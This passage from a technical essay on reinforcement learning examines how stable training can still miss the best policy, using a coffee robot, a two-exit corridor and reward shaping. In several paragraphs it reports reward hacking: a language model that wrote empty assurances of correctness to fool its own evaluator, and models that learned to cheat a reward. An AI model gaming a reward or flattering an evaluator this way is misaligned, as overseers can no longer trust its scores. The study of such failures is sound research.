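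Training plots should show behaviour as well as return, since either can change while the other stays flat. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, runs with small batches kept improving on unseen problems of the kind they trained on, while their scores on other tests stagnated early. Looking at only one of these curves would have misled a reader about whether training was over.

### Objectives that take longer to learn

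A second coffee robot starts from the same point but is trained under objective B with a penalty of 30. The short route is still best, but only by 13 to 12. The slope is a quarter of what it was under A, and the robot needs about 30,000 updates to change routes, compared with 7,500 under A. After 10,000 updates, the robot trained under B still takes the long route, while the one trained under A takes the short one. This difference recurs in every run and both loss curves are flat, even though both objectives rank the short route first.

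At this training budget, the comparison measures how fast the robots learn, not which route the objective favours. A sweep of training lengths up to 40,000 updates would show this, because the difference disappears with longer training.

Real objectives can differ by much more than a factor of four in how quickly they are learned. *In reinforcement learning, all objective functions are not equal* (Laroche and van Seijen, 2018) describes training a deep network to reproduce optimal returns that had already been calculated for various objectives. The network only had to copy known values, with no trial and error, yet some objectives were still several orders of magnitude easier to learn than others, depending on the discount factor and on how the task was divided into subtasks. If the differences are similar for an agent that learns by trial and error, training two or four times as long will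 not make a comparison fair.

Comparing two conditions at equal budgets can mislead even when they share an objective. Khatri and colleagues found that some training methods led at small budgets but fell behind at large ones. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score. A sweep should therefore extend well past the point where the curves might cross, though researchers can't know that point in advance.

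### Plateaus from missing gradients

Training can also stall because the algorithm runs out of usable comparisons. In GRPO, a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward produces no update, as Mendi and Bent pointed out for their model that decides when to speak. If each rollout has a 1% chance of being right, about 92% of groups of eight (0.99⁸) contain no right answer. If the chance is 20%, about 17% of groups contain none.

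*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports that groups of answers that are all right or all wrong become more common as training goes on. The model gets easy prompts right every time and still gets hard prompts wrong every time. The loss curve flattens in both cases, although the model can still improve on the hard prompts.

Changes to the algorithm can help. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary rollout with the maximum reward to every group before computing the average. In a group of eight wrong answers, each then scores about a third of a standard deviation below that average, so the model becomes less likely to repeat them. If there are only two possible decisions, this makes the right one more likely, but in open-ended problems the model still has to find a right answer among many wrong ones.

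Mendi and Bent tested whether a shortage of gradient explained their plateau. They made rollouts more varied by raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.0, doubled the group size to 16, and extended training from 150 to 250 iterations. The share of groups without a signal fell from about 15 in 16 to about 3 in 16. They estimate that these changes provided five to ten times as much usable gradient, but the model's scores on held-out conversations levelled off at the same value. They conclude that undertraining is unlikely to be the cause.

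The experiment makes undertraining less likely, but it changed three settings at once. A group of 16 is two groups of eight combined, so doubling the group size can at most double the share of groups with a signal, from 1 in 16 to 2 in 16. Most of the rise to 13 in 16 must therefore have come from the higher temperature or from changes in the policy during training.

It is also unclear which prompts supplied the extra gradient. Mendi and Bent attribute the plateau to prompts where the model is confidently wrong. Those prompts may still have given no signal, and the new gradient may have come from prompts where the model was already uncertain or usually right. They also tracked progress on only 60 conversations. If speaking was the correct choice in 13% of them, as in the full dataset, there were about eight such cases, too few to detect a modest improvement.

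Another problem is that the plot shows macro-F1, whereas the accuracy reward counts correct decisions. If speaking is right in 13% of the training prompts as well, a model that always stays silent would earn an average reward of 0.87, while the policy trained on the accuracy reward would earn about 0.66, judging by its reported error rates. Yet the silent model's macro-F1 would be only about 0.47, below the trained policy's 0.52. If speaking were right in half of the prompts, the trained policy would also earn more reward, 0.64 compared with 0.50. So a plateau in macro-F1 does not show that the reward has reached its maximum, and if speaking is right in only 13% of the training prompts, it clearly had not.

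GRPO changed this model's behavior substantially under a different reward. In a single run, Mendi and Bent subtracted half a point whenever the model stayed silent when it should have spoken. The model then missed 16% of the moments when it should have spoken, down from 58% before reinforcement learning, but it spoke at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, up from 23%. This counts against the idea that the earlier runs levelled off because the algorithm couldn't change the policy at all.

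### Behaviour that changes late

A policy can also behave the same way for a long time and then change. Much of the evidence comes from *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

An early example is the work of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid with a reward that penalised jerky flying too little. At first, more training also improved the intended score, which gave smooth flying its full weight. Later it made that score worse. (The sudden shifts in behaviour that the same researchers report came from using larger networks, not from longer training.)

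Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, compared two rewards for training a language model on grade-school mathematics, keeping everything else the same. One reward gave a point for an answer that matched the known solution. The other was based on the probability that an evaluator, in this case the model itself, would reply "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% under both rewards, and the two curves stayed close together across six trials.

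When Rentschler and Roberts trained far beyond the plateau with the evaluator's reward, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Had they stopped at the plateau, it would have been reasonable to conclude that the choice of reward hardly affected accuracy. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer must be correct, or to repeat the answer many times, and the evaluator scored these responses highly. Averaging the judgments of four evaluators did not prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the prompts did, and showing it on just 1% limited the collapse to a slight decline.

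The objective shifted during training because the evaluator was learning along with the model. That can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, since accuracy also peaked and then began to fall with two frozen evaluators.

Verma describes a similar episode with a language-model agent that makes search queries. Around step 500, its training score was rising and it answered about 27% of held-out questions correctly. At step 1,000, the training score was still up, but accuracy had fallen to about 20%. He says the two diverged permanently at step 1,302. Doubling the maximum length did not help, so he attributed the problem to the shape of the reward.

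How late the change comes depends on the starting weights. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models first learned from example solutions, some of which showed cheating, and then trained on a reward they could earn by cheating. Their cheating rate started near zero, but they learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps, and in two models the rate peaked at 80% to 90%. Models whose examples contained more cheating started earlier. In some models, performance on the real task levelled off just before they turned to cheating.

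These late policies score higher on the objective than the earlier ones did, so they are not optimisation failures. If anything, the earlier good behaviour was the optimisation artifact, because it lasted only until training found behaviour that earned more reward. A sweep limited to short training runs would have found the good behaviour at every budget, and that stability would have seemed to support an explanation that longer training showed to be wrong.

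### Forecasting beyond the longest run

Instead of training for longer, researchers can fit a curve to the results so far and extend it. Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve for the average reward R on held-out problems after an amount of compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / [1 + (C_half / C)^k]

R₀ is the starting level, R_max is the ceiling, C_half is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and k is the steepness. With k = 2, close to the value for their best method, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_half, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. The last doubling adds so little that many people would call the curve flat.

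The forecasts were accurate. In one case, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time correctly predicted the next 50,000. The uncertainty in the ceiling, estimated from three repeated runs, was about 0.02.

However, R_max is the ceiling of a training method, not of the objective. When Khatri and colleagues made one part of the calculation more precise, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, though the reward function stayed the same. A run of the less precise version could have levelled off as predicted, and more compute would never have raised it to 0.61.

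*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the plateau of such a curve usually appears only at compute budgets far larger than most researchers have. It compares the S-shaped curve with one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both fitted the measured results almost perfectly, so a good fit is poor evidence that a ceiling is near. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

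All these forecasts predict scores. The collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed happened while the reward was still rising, so even a perfect forecast of the reward would not have revealed it.

A budget sweep can rule out explanations that depend on stopping at a particular point within the sweep's range. If two objectives lead to different routes at every budget from 1,000 to 100,000 updates, the difference is not due to stopping at 10,000. In the coffee example, the sweep would also have revealed that one robot needed 30,000 updates to change routes. But how long the loss curve stays flat depends on the starting point. Under A, a robot that initially takes the short route on one trip in 300,000, instead of one in 3,000, needs about 750,000 updates to change routes, and its loss curve is still flat at 100,000.

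## Training that is stable and still misses the best policy

Each of the four stability checks can miss something, and so can all four together. The following example is small enough to check by hand. It passes all four checks, but the difference between its two groups of agents comes entirely from systematic optimisation error.

### A corridor with two exits

An agent starts at position 0 of a corridor. If it moves left there, it leaves by the near exit and earns 1. If it moves right, it reaches position 1. A left move at any position from 1 to 19 ends the episode with a reward of 0. The twentieth move to the right, at position 19, takes the agent out by the far exit and earns 10. With no discounting, the best policy is to move right every time.

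The agent uses Q-learning with a table that has one entry, Q(s, a), for each position s and move a. After every move it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and the maximum is the higher of the two entries at the next position, or 0 if the episode is over. All entries start at 0. The agent picks the move with the higher entry and breaks ties at random. On one move in ten it ignores the table and picks at random, so a move with the lower entry has a 5% chance.

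Within the first few episodes, the agent almost certainly takes the near exit. That entry rises above 0 at any learning rate, and afterwards the agent moves right at the start only 5% of the time. Further along, every reward so far has been 0, so every entry is still 0 and the agent chooses at random. To reach the far exit it must choose correctly 19 times in a row. The chance per episode is

0.05 × 2⁻¹⁹ ≈ 0.000000095

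or about 1 in 10 million. In 100,000 episodes, fewer than 1% of runs reach the far exit even once, and the learning rate appears nowhere in the calculation.

Even a run that gets there would keep using the near exit, because the first success changes only the entry at position 19. To pass the value back, the agent has to reach position 18 again and move right, which happens about once in 5 million episodes, then do the same at position 17, and so on. The average waits add up to 20 × (2²⁰ − 1), or about 21 million episodes, even at a learning rate of 1, the fastest possible here.

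More random exploration doesn't help much. Even if every move in training were random, the agent would reach the far exit about once in a million episodes and would need about 2 million episodes on average to learn the route. A sweep over the exploration rate with 100,000 episodes per run would therefore almost always give the same result.

This error differs from the earlier ones. The coffee robot went wrong because random moves made the ramp look worse than it was. Here, an agent that headed right would earn about 3.6 per episode even with the random moves, well above 1. Unlike the restricted planner in the Reactivity Maze, this agent's table can represent the better policy, but the agent never collects the experience it would need to learn it.

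### The same corridor with a shaped reward

We could train a second group of agents with a small added reward for progress. Designers often add such rewards to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*, but the added rewards can easily change the task by accident. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

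*Potential-based shaping* avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal policies are the same with and without this addition. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other change guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

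The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts that potential when the agent leaves, so over an episode the shaping rewards sum to the final state's potential minus the first state's. If the final potential is always zero, this sum is −Φ(start), which no policy can affect. Shaping therefore preserves the order of all policies, including suboptimal ones.

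In the corridor, let the potential be 1.1 times the position, and zero once the episode has ended:

| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left at position 0 (near exit) | 1 | 1 |
| Right at positions 0 to 18 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Right at position 19 (far exit) | 10 | 10 − 20.9 = −10.9 |
| Left at position k, from 1 to 19 | 0 | −1.1k |

The full path still gives a return of 19 × 1.1 − 10.9 = 10. An agent that makes a wrong move at position k loses the 1.1k it has collected, so it ends with 0. The near exit still gives a return of 1. Every complete episode has the same return under both objectives because the starting position has a potential of zero.

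Learning is different, though, because each step to the right now earns an immediate reward. At the starting position, the entry for the near exit cannot exceed 1, while the entry for moving right approaches a value of at least 1.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for moving right becomes the larger one after at most 23 tries, which random moves alone provide in about 460 episodes. From positions 1 to 9, a single try of either move puts right ahead of left permanently.

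The agent takes longer to learn the end of the corridor. The far exit looks bad at first, with a reward of −10.9 against a starting entry of 0, and the agent has to learn that the wrong move at position 19 is worse, at −20.9. At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about seven tries of the wrong move. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gives a condition for effective shaping that would keep every potential in this corridor below 10. The example breaks this condition from position 10 onwards, so a designer could improve the shaping, but at any learning rate from 0.01 to 1, practically every run still takes the far exit after 20,000 episodes.

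### Passing every check

Suppose researchers train 20 agents on each reward for 100,000 episodes. All the agents trained on the plain reward leave by the near exit, and all those trained on the shaped reward leave by the far one. A permutation test gives a p-value of about 1 in 70 billion. The result is the same at every learning rate from 0.01 to 1 and every training length from 20,000 to 100,000 episodes. Both loss curves settle at zero because each agent correctly predicts the rewards on the route it takes.

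The assignment claim is true, since changing the objective reliably changed the policy. The robustness claim is true over a wide range of settings. The optimum claim is false, because the far exit scores higher than the near exit under both objectives, by 10 to 1. Let b be the share of test episodes that end at the near exit. Its optimal value, b\*, is 0 under both objectives. The systematic error d is 1 under the plain reward and 0 under the shaped one, which accounts for all of the measured difference.

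Neither reward favors a small, quick gain over a larger, later one. Without discounting, the number of steps does not affect the return. A researcher who did not know about the far exit might wrongly conclude that the plain reward makes agents prefer the small, quick gain.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives another way to see the mistake. It compares a Q-learning agent that has shaped rewards with one that has plain rewards and a table that starts with Φ(s) added to every entry. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experience, the two agents make exactly the same updates. If they also choose moves by the differences between entries, as the corridor agents do, they have the same chance of making each move. The experiment with two rewards is therefore equivalent to one with a single reward and two starting tables, so a researcher could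 attribute the same behaviour to the objective or to a setting.

A sweep of starting values would have exposed the error. If all entries start at 10, an agent with the plain reward learns the best route quickly at any learning rate. Trying a left move lowers its entry, while the entries for moving right stay at 10, so the agent tries left at most once at each of the 20 positions before the entry for right is higher at all of them. Wiewiora notes that, generally, in tasks where an agent must find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search take exponentially long, while optimistic values keep it manageable in environments without chance.

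Müller and Kudenko found in an experiment that starting values can matter a lot. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with the best achievable return from each square as the potential, which is about as much help as shaping can give. The shaped reward was the same each time, but the agent learned quickly when all the starting values were 0 and had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps when they were all 1 or all −1.

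Researchers who use the theorem to argue that two objectives share a best policy should check how episodes end. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that shaping can change the optimal policy if episodes end in states with a non-zero potential. Müller and Kudenko add that this applies to time limits. If training stopped each corridor episode after ten moves and let the agent keep its potential, ten steps to the right would earn 11 without reaching an exit. The theorem also assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews twelve families of methods for adaptive rewards, where the classical guarantee may need extra conditions.

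### Agents that fail in the same way every time

The corridor is artificial, but low variation at a poor level of performance is common enough in real methods to mislead people. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026) gives a recent example, using a language model as the optimiser. The model proposes the numbers that define a simple controller, receives the controller's score, and proposes new numbers. In the paper's version, R2PO, a second call to the model also reviews what the controller did and suggests a revision.

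They measured stability as the gap between a method's best score during training and its average score. A small gap is meant to show that the method keeps good policies once it finds them. One of their ten tasks was MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car loses a point per step and has 200 steps, so a score of −200 means it never got out.

| Method | Average score | Best score | Gap |
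|---|---|---|---|
| ProPS (scores only) | −199.3 | −191.8 | 7.5 |
| R2PO | −147.8 | −111.0 | 36.8 |

By this measure ProPS is much more stable, but only because it hardly ever got the car out of the valley. Abu Hara and colleagues warn that small gaps "may also reflect uniformly poor performance", and they mark three such cases in their results.

Repeated runs would not have revealed the problem. DQN, a standard deep-learning version of Q-learning, averaged −199.99 on the same task, with a standard deviation of 0.02 over ten runs. More training might not have revealed it either. DQN's best score averaged −197 after 4,000 episodes and, in an earlier study, −194 after 8,000. In that study, A2C's best score was exactly −200 in every run.

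All of these methods had the same reward, and −111 is far better than −200 by that reward, so leaving the car in the valley was not the best policy under the objective. The better policy from another method revealed the failure. The comparison does not show that DQN is a bad algorithm, since 4,000 episodes is little training and the settings were mostly presets. ProPS was not bound to fail either, since its best score averaged −126 with twice the episodes and a larger language model.

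### Good policies from the wrong reward

Systematic effects of training can also hide a difference between objectives. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. They replaced the true rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents in total, using five algorithms.

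On a task where a simulated hopping robot has to move forward fast without falling, agents trained on these wrong rewards often did better than the policy that had produced the recordings, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

Li and colleagues trace this to a combination of the algorithm and the data. Offline algorithms are usually *pessimistic*, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences are not in the recordings. An agent that maximises these values tries to stay in situations the recordings cover. In the hopping task, a recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly good. The agent therefore has to keep hopping to stay within the data for long, whatever the reward.

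The explanation is convincing because it predicts where the effect should disappear. In the recordings of a simulated running robot called halfcheetah, every episode has the same length, so length does not distinguish good recordings from bad ones. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that imitated the data. The true reward also mattered more when the recordings came from a varied mixture of policies, because an agent could then stay within the data in many ways. The effect also depended on the algorithm. CQL, one of the five, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a walking task.

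If training on a reward and training on its negative lead to similar policies, the measured difference between the objectives is small even though their best policies are very different. Errors largely hide that difference here, whereas in the corridor they created a difference between objectives that had the same best policy. Someone who trained only on the true reward would also get a stable result, and would be tempted to conclude that the robot hops because the reward favors hopping.

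Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. Their score is the best achievable return divided by the amount by which the worst of the three controls falls short of it. If the best return is 100 and the worst control reaches 80, the score is 100/20 = 5. If the worst control reaches 0, the score is 1, which means the data and algorithm produced no return without the right reward. The same control is useful for comparing two objectives, because a behaviour that also appears when the reward is zero everywhere needs an explanation other than the objective.

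The control would not have exposed the error in the corridor. With a reward of zero everywhere, all entries stay at 0 and the agent takes the near exit about half the time, but with the plain reward it takes that exit every time. The reward clearly affects the policy, but the policy is still not the best one.

### When the assignment claim is enough

Many people who compare objectives don't need a claim about which policy is optimal. An engineer training agents in this corridor, with this algorithm and budget, wants to know which exit they will use. The experiment predicts that reliably, even though a better policy exists under the plain reward. Shaping depends on the same reasoning. Ng and colleagues recommended it because it can greatly shorten training without changing the best policy, and a designer who chooses a shaped reward is choosing what the algorithm will learn in the time available.

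The prediction is only as good as the match between the experiment and its later use. Starting the table at 10 instead of 0 would reverse it for the plain reward. So would a shorter corridor. If the far exit is n correct moves away, an agent with the plain reward and a learning rate of 1 needs on average 20 × (2ⁿ − 1) episodes to learn the route:

| Correct moves to the far exit | Average episodes needed |
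|---|---|
| 5 | 620 |
| 10 | about 20,000 |
| 15 | about 660,000 |
| 20 | about 21 million |

With 100,000 episodes, nearly all agents with the plain reward would find the best route in a corridor of ten moves, and hardly any would in a corridor of fifteen. Someone who knew that exploration caused the original result would expect the difference between the rewards to vanish in the shorter corridor, but someone who had attributed the result to a preference for quick gains would not.

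The first row also supports a second defence of the usual argument, that the systematic error may be negligible in small or thoroughly explored tasks. At five moves the error is negligible, and researchers who took the stable policy to be the best one would happen to be right. But in a task that small, as in the Reactivity Maze, they can usually compute the best policy, so they have little reason to infer it from stability.

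In larger tasks, it is hard to know whether exploration was thorough. Agreement between seeds doesn't show this, and visit counts are a better guide. In 100,000 episodes with the plain reward, an agent in the long corridor reaches position 5 about 300 times on average, position 10 about ten times, and position 19 about 0.02 times, so the data contain almost nothing about the far end. Counts are less useful when situations rarely repeat exactly, as in robot control or conversation, and they show only where an error is possible.

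Researchers can also defend the optimum claim by redefining the objective. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward subject to staying within the data, so researchers could call this the real objective and say that the agents did well on it. That is a fair description if they state the constraint in advance and apply it to both conditions. They could similarly describe the corridor agent as maximising its return over the exits it has found. But which exits it has found depends on how training went, so the new objective already contains the optimisation error. With enough freedom to redefine the objective, every learned policy is optimal for some objective, and the optimum claim is no longer about the reward that the researchers chose. To test the claim about that reward, they have to score the rival policy with it.

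## Tests that examine the objective directly

If any other policy scores higher on objective A, the policy trained under A is not optimal for A. Every comparison of two objectives already includes a policy that might do so, because researchers can also score the policy trained under B on A.

### Cross-scoring

In *cross-scoring*, researchers run all the finished policies through the same test episodes and work out each policy's average return under every objective in the comparison. This takes no further training. Here is an invented result:

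| | Policy trained under A | Policy trained under B |
|---|---|---|
| Score under objective A | 8 | 5 |
| Score under objective B | 3 | 6 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, since two objectives can use different scales. Under A, the policy trained under A is ahead by 3 points, and under B the other policy is ahead by 3. The difference in behaviour fits the objectives. Now change one number:

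| | Policy trained under A | Policy trained under B |
|---|---|---|
| Score under objective A | 8 | 9 |
| Score under objective B | 3 | 6 |

The policy trained under B now performs better on A's task than the policy trained under A. Policy A is therefore not optimal for A, however steady its training was. This result does not affect the assignment claim.

Cross-scoring would have exposed the error in the corridor with two exits and the error that kept the coffee robot off the ramp with a penalty of 30.

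A table that fits the objectives does not prove the optimum claim, because it compares only two policies and the claim is about all of them. Suppose the office also has a lift that delivers the coffee in two steps without spilling, worth 18 under both objectives, and neither robot ever tried it. With a penalty of 60, the short route beats the long one 16 to 12 under A and loses 10 to 12 under B. The table fits the objectives, but both robots missed the best route, which is the same under A and B. Adding policies from other seeds, budgets and algorithms may reveal a better policy, but it can't rule one out.

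Noise in the test can also mislead. With a penalty of 30, a trip over the ramp returns 16 nine times out of ten and −14 when the robot spills, for an average of 13. In a test of 100 trips, the robot spills at least 14 times in about 12% of cases, and its average then falls below the long route's 12. An 80% chance of detecting this one-point difference at the usual significance threshold requires about 640 trips. Giving both policies the same starting positions and random events can reduce that number, because some of the luck then cancels out.

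More test trips are the right solution here, although they could not replace more seeds for the assignment claim. The question is whether one particular policy is optimal, and a single rival that truly scores higher shows that it is not. But if the rival is the best of forty, its score is probably inflated by luck, so researchers should test it again on new episodes.

The score must also be the quantity the claim is about. If the objective includes a discount factor or an entropy bonus, the score has to include it too. Test conditions matter for the same reason. If the researchers left the coffee robot's random moves on during the test, the short route would score 10 under B instead of 13, and the table would wrongly appear to fit the objectives.

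For some objectives, it isn't obvious how to score a rival plan. The active objective in the Reactivity Maze, for example, contains weights that depend on the plan itself. Researchers could score a rival plan with its own weights or with those of the plan it is being compared with, and the two scores may differ.

### Rivals written by hand

A rival policy can be written by hand instead of trained. "Always move right" is a complete policy for the corridor, and it would have beaten every agent trained on the plain reward. The optimal score is at least as high as that of any hand-written policy. Hand-written policies can also reveal a failing that all the trained policies share, as a script for taking the lift would.

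*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses scripted policies to find out whether strange behaviour comes from the training or from the reward. It introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes a reward function, an algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. Each task comes with the environment's original reward, called the *reference reward*, which the model does not see when it writes its own.

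In two of the tasks, both from the HumanoidBench collection, a simulated humanoid must walk or crawl. The reference reward multiplies terms for posture, low effort and a speed close to 1 metre per second. Two of the researchers watched clips of 67 learned policies and rated how natural the movement looked. Nine policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

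Training might have been the cause, since reinforcement learning often finds odd solutions. To test this, the researchers scored two scripted policies, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both received a reference reward similar to that of the nine learned policies. The scripts involved no training, so their scores cannot be an artifact of optimisation.

The scripts establish that the reference reward permits strange movement, but not that it ranks such movement highest, since an ordinary walk at the target speed might score as well or better. If the ordinary walk scored clearly better, the learned policies would have fallen short of the reference reward's optimum. If it scored the same, the reward would not favor either gait, and something else in training must have determined which one the policies learned. Scoring a third script or a recording of an ordinary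 walk could distinguish these cases.

The learned policies were trained on rewards written by the language model, and many of the systems used the reference reward only to pick among them. The strange gaits could therefore come from the generated rewards. The nine cases also do not show that high-scoring policies in particular move unnaturally, because 70 of the raters' 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, regardless of the policy's score.

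In the same study, a policy that learned to scratch a patient's itch with a robot arm did well on the reference reward but badly on a second reward meant to capture human preferences. At one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

Checking that a reward scores an expert above another policy is informative only if the other policy is also good. In part of their work, the BIRD researchers checked before training that each new reward gave a scripted expert a higher score than a policy that moved at random. All of the roughly 600 rewards passed.

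### Training again from the rival's policy

Researchers can also take the finished policy B and continue training it under objective A, with the settings they used for A. They should continue policy A under A for just as long, in case extra training alone changes the behaviour. Several results are possible:

| Behaviour after the restart | Score under A, compared with policy A | What follows |
|---|---|---|
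| Changes to policy A's | Equal | Both starting points lead to the same behaviour |
| Stays like policy B's | Higher | Policy A was not optimal |
| Stays like policy B's | Equal | Objective A does not choose between them |
| Stays like policy B's | Lower | The restarted run is stuck, and policy A may be optimal |
| Becomes something new | Higher | Policy A was not optimal |

The last row is the main reason to resume training as well as cross-score. Policy B might score only 5 under objective A when training resumes but reach 11 after some practice, because it has already learned a skill that policy A never discovered. The original table, with 8 against 5, could not show this.

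Restarting training from the better policy also helps to identify the kind of error. The run should keep that policy if policy A missed it only because it never explored far enough, but will abandon it if the training method distorts the comparison. For example, with a penalty of 30 and random moves on the ramp, a robot that starts on the short route will go back to the long one, because the long route has the higher return in training. So a return to policy A's behaviour does not prove that the behaviour is optimal.

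If a robot keeps taking the same route during training, that also doesn't prove the objective favors that route, unless we know the scores. With a penalty of 60, the long route scores 12 under B and the short route scores 10. But a robot that initially takes the short route on all but one of 3,000 trips, and learns by plain gradient ascent at a rate of 0.1, needs about 15,000 updates to switch to the long one.

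If the algorithm also predicts returns, the predictions it learned under B can be badly wrong under A. In the corridor, an agent trained on the shaped reward predicts −10.9 for the last step, where the plain reward is 10. Copying such predictions could drive the agent away from a good policy before it corrects them. It is safer to hold the policy fixed at first while the predictions adjust to the new objective.

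Some of the systems in BIRD routinely start each new policy from the best one so far, even though the reward has changed. They do this to save training, not to test the objective. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that four of 30 design choices clearly improved scores, and these warm starts were not among them. The scores don't show how much of the old behaviour survived. Another system, ROSKA, starts from a blend of the previous best policy and random weights. Training from a series of such blends could show how close to the rival's policy a run has to start to find the same behaviour.

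### Solving the task exactly

Cross-scoring, scripts and restarts all depend on finding a better policy. In a small task with known rules, researchers can calculate the best one. The standard method, *value iteration*, gives every state s a value V(s), initially zero, and repeatedly replaces it with

V(s) ← max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the expected reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. When the values stop changing, an action that achieves the maximum in each state is optimal. The calculation has no exploration, learning rate or seed. In the corridor, 20 sweeps through the positions are enough to carry the value of the far exit back to the start.

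Exact solutions can show that a reward favors behavior its designer did not intend. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and settings to train the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as valid if its optimal policy matched that of the task score, and 53% of the experts chose rewards that failed this test.

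They found that experts tend to treat a reward as a grade for each situation, whereas the algorithm adds the rewards up. An invented reward shows how this goes wrong. Let the agent earn 1 on a step when it has eaten, 0.3 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both. The order looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns 0.3 per step. An agent that does the task eats for about ten steps, becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back:

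| Distance from food to water | Reward per round trip | Steps per round trip | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 10 − 3 + 1.2 = 8.2 | 17 | 0.48 |
| 6 steps | 10 − 6 + 2.1 = 6.1 | 23 | 0.27 |

The table ignores the risk of becoming thirsty again on the way back, which makes the round trips somewhat worse but doesn't change the order. Doing the task yields more reward at a distance of three steps, but staying at the water yields more at six. An agent that drinks for 200 steps would then have found a better policy under this reward than the one its designer wanted, though someone watching it might blame the training.

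A problem can't be solved exactly when it has too many states or when nobody knows its rules well enough to write them down. Hidden information increases the number of states, because each state must then include what the agent knows. The Reactivity Maze is still easily small enough, with at most 525 cases from seven locations, five knob settings, three states of knowledge about the goal and five time steps. Solving them exactly gives the best policy for expected reward. The free-energy objectives need a different calculation because they score whole distributions over futures.

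When a task is too large to solve, researchers can instead build a task around a known solution. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) start with a policy and a value function and construct an environment in which both are optimal. They hide the solution from the learning algorithm and use it only to measure how far the learned policy falls short of optimal.

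Here is a one-dimensional case of their construction. Let s be the distance from a target and a the agent's push, and choose s² as the lowest total cost still to come. One version of the recipe then gives the motion ds/dt = −s/2 + a and a running cost of 2s² + a². For any push, the running cost plus the rate at which s² changes is

2s² + a² + 2s(−s/2 + a) = (a + s)²

This is zero if a = −s and positive for any other push, so a = −s is optimal. No search was necessary.

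For tasks that proceed in discrete steps, Ouerdane and colleagues use a similar certificate, and it suggests a useful check for comparisons of objectives. Researchers could keep one environment and give each action the cost

c(s, a) = V(s) − γ × average of V(s′) + k(s, a)

where k is zero for the action they want to be optimal and positive for all others. With two choices of k, they get two objectives whose best policies they know. They can then train on both and see whether the measured difference in behaviour matches the true one.

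A good result on such a task doesn't guarantee a good result on the researchers' own task, which may be harder to explore. The reference policy must also have the same information as the learner. Ouerdane and colleagues warn that if an agent can't see part of the state, comparing it with an optimal policy that uses the full state mixes up learning errors with the effect of missing information.

### Control objectives

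Researchers can also add objectives for which they know in advance how the best policies should compare. The simplest is a copy of objective A under another label. The two groups of runs should differ only by chance, so a large, repeatable difference suggests a fault in the experiment, such as a default setting that differs between two configuration files. Systematic optimisation error affects both copies equally, so this control can't detect it.

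Training a second group of robots on a shaped version of A can reveal whether training has missed the optimum. By the theorem on potential-based shaping, both versions have the same optimal policies. If the two groups behave consistently differently, and no policies tie for best, at least one group has missed the optimum. If shaping alone changes the robots' routes as much as switching from A to B does, the change after the switch is weak evidence about which policies the two objectives rank highest. Finding no difference between the groups is less informative, since both may have missed the same better policy.

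Li and colleagues used random rewards as a control for offline agents, and the same control works for language models. If a coin toss decides whether each answer earns 1 or 0, every policy has an expected reward of one half. Every policy is therefore optimal, so the objective can't explain a consistent change in behaviour.

### When random rewards improved mathematics

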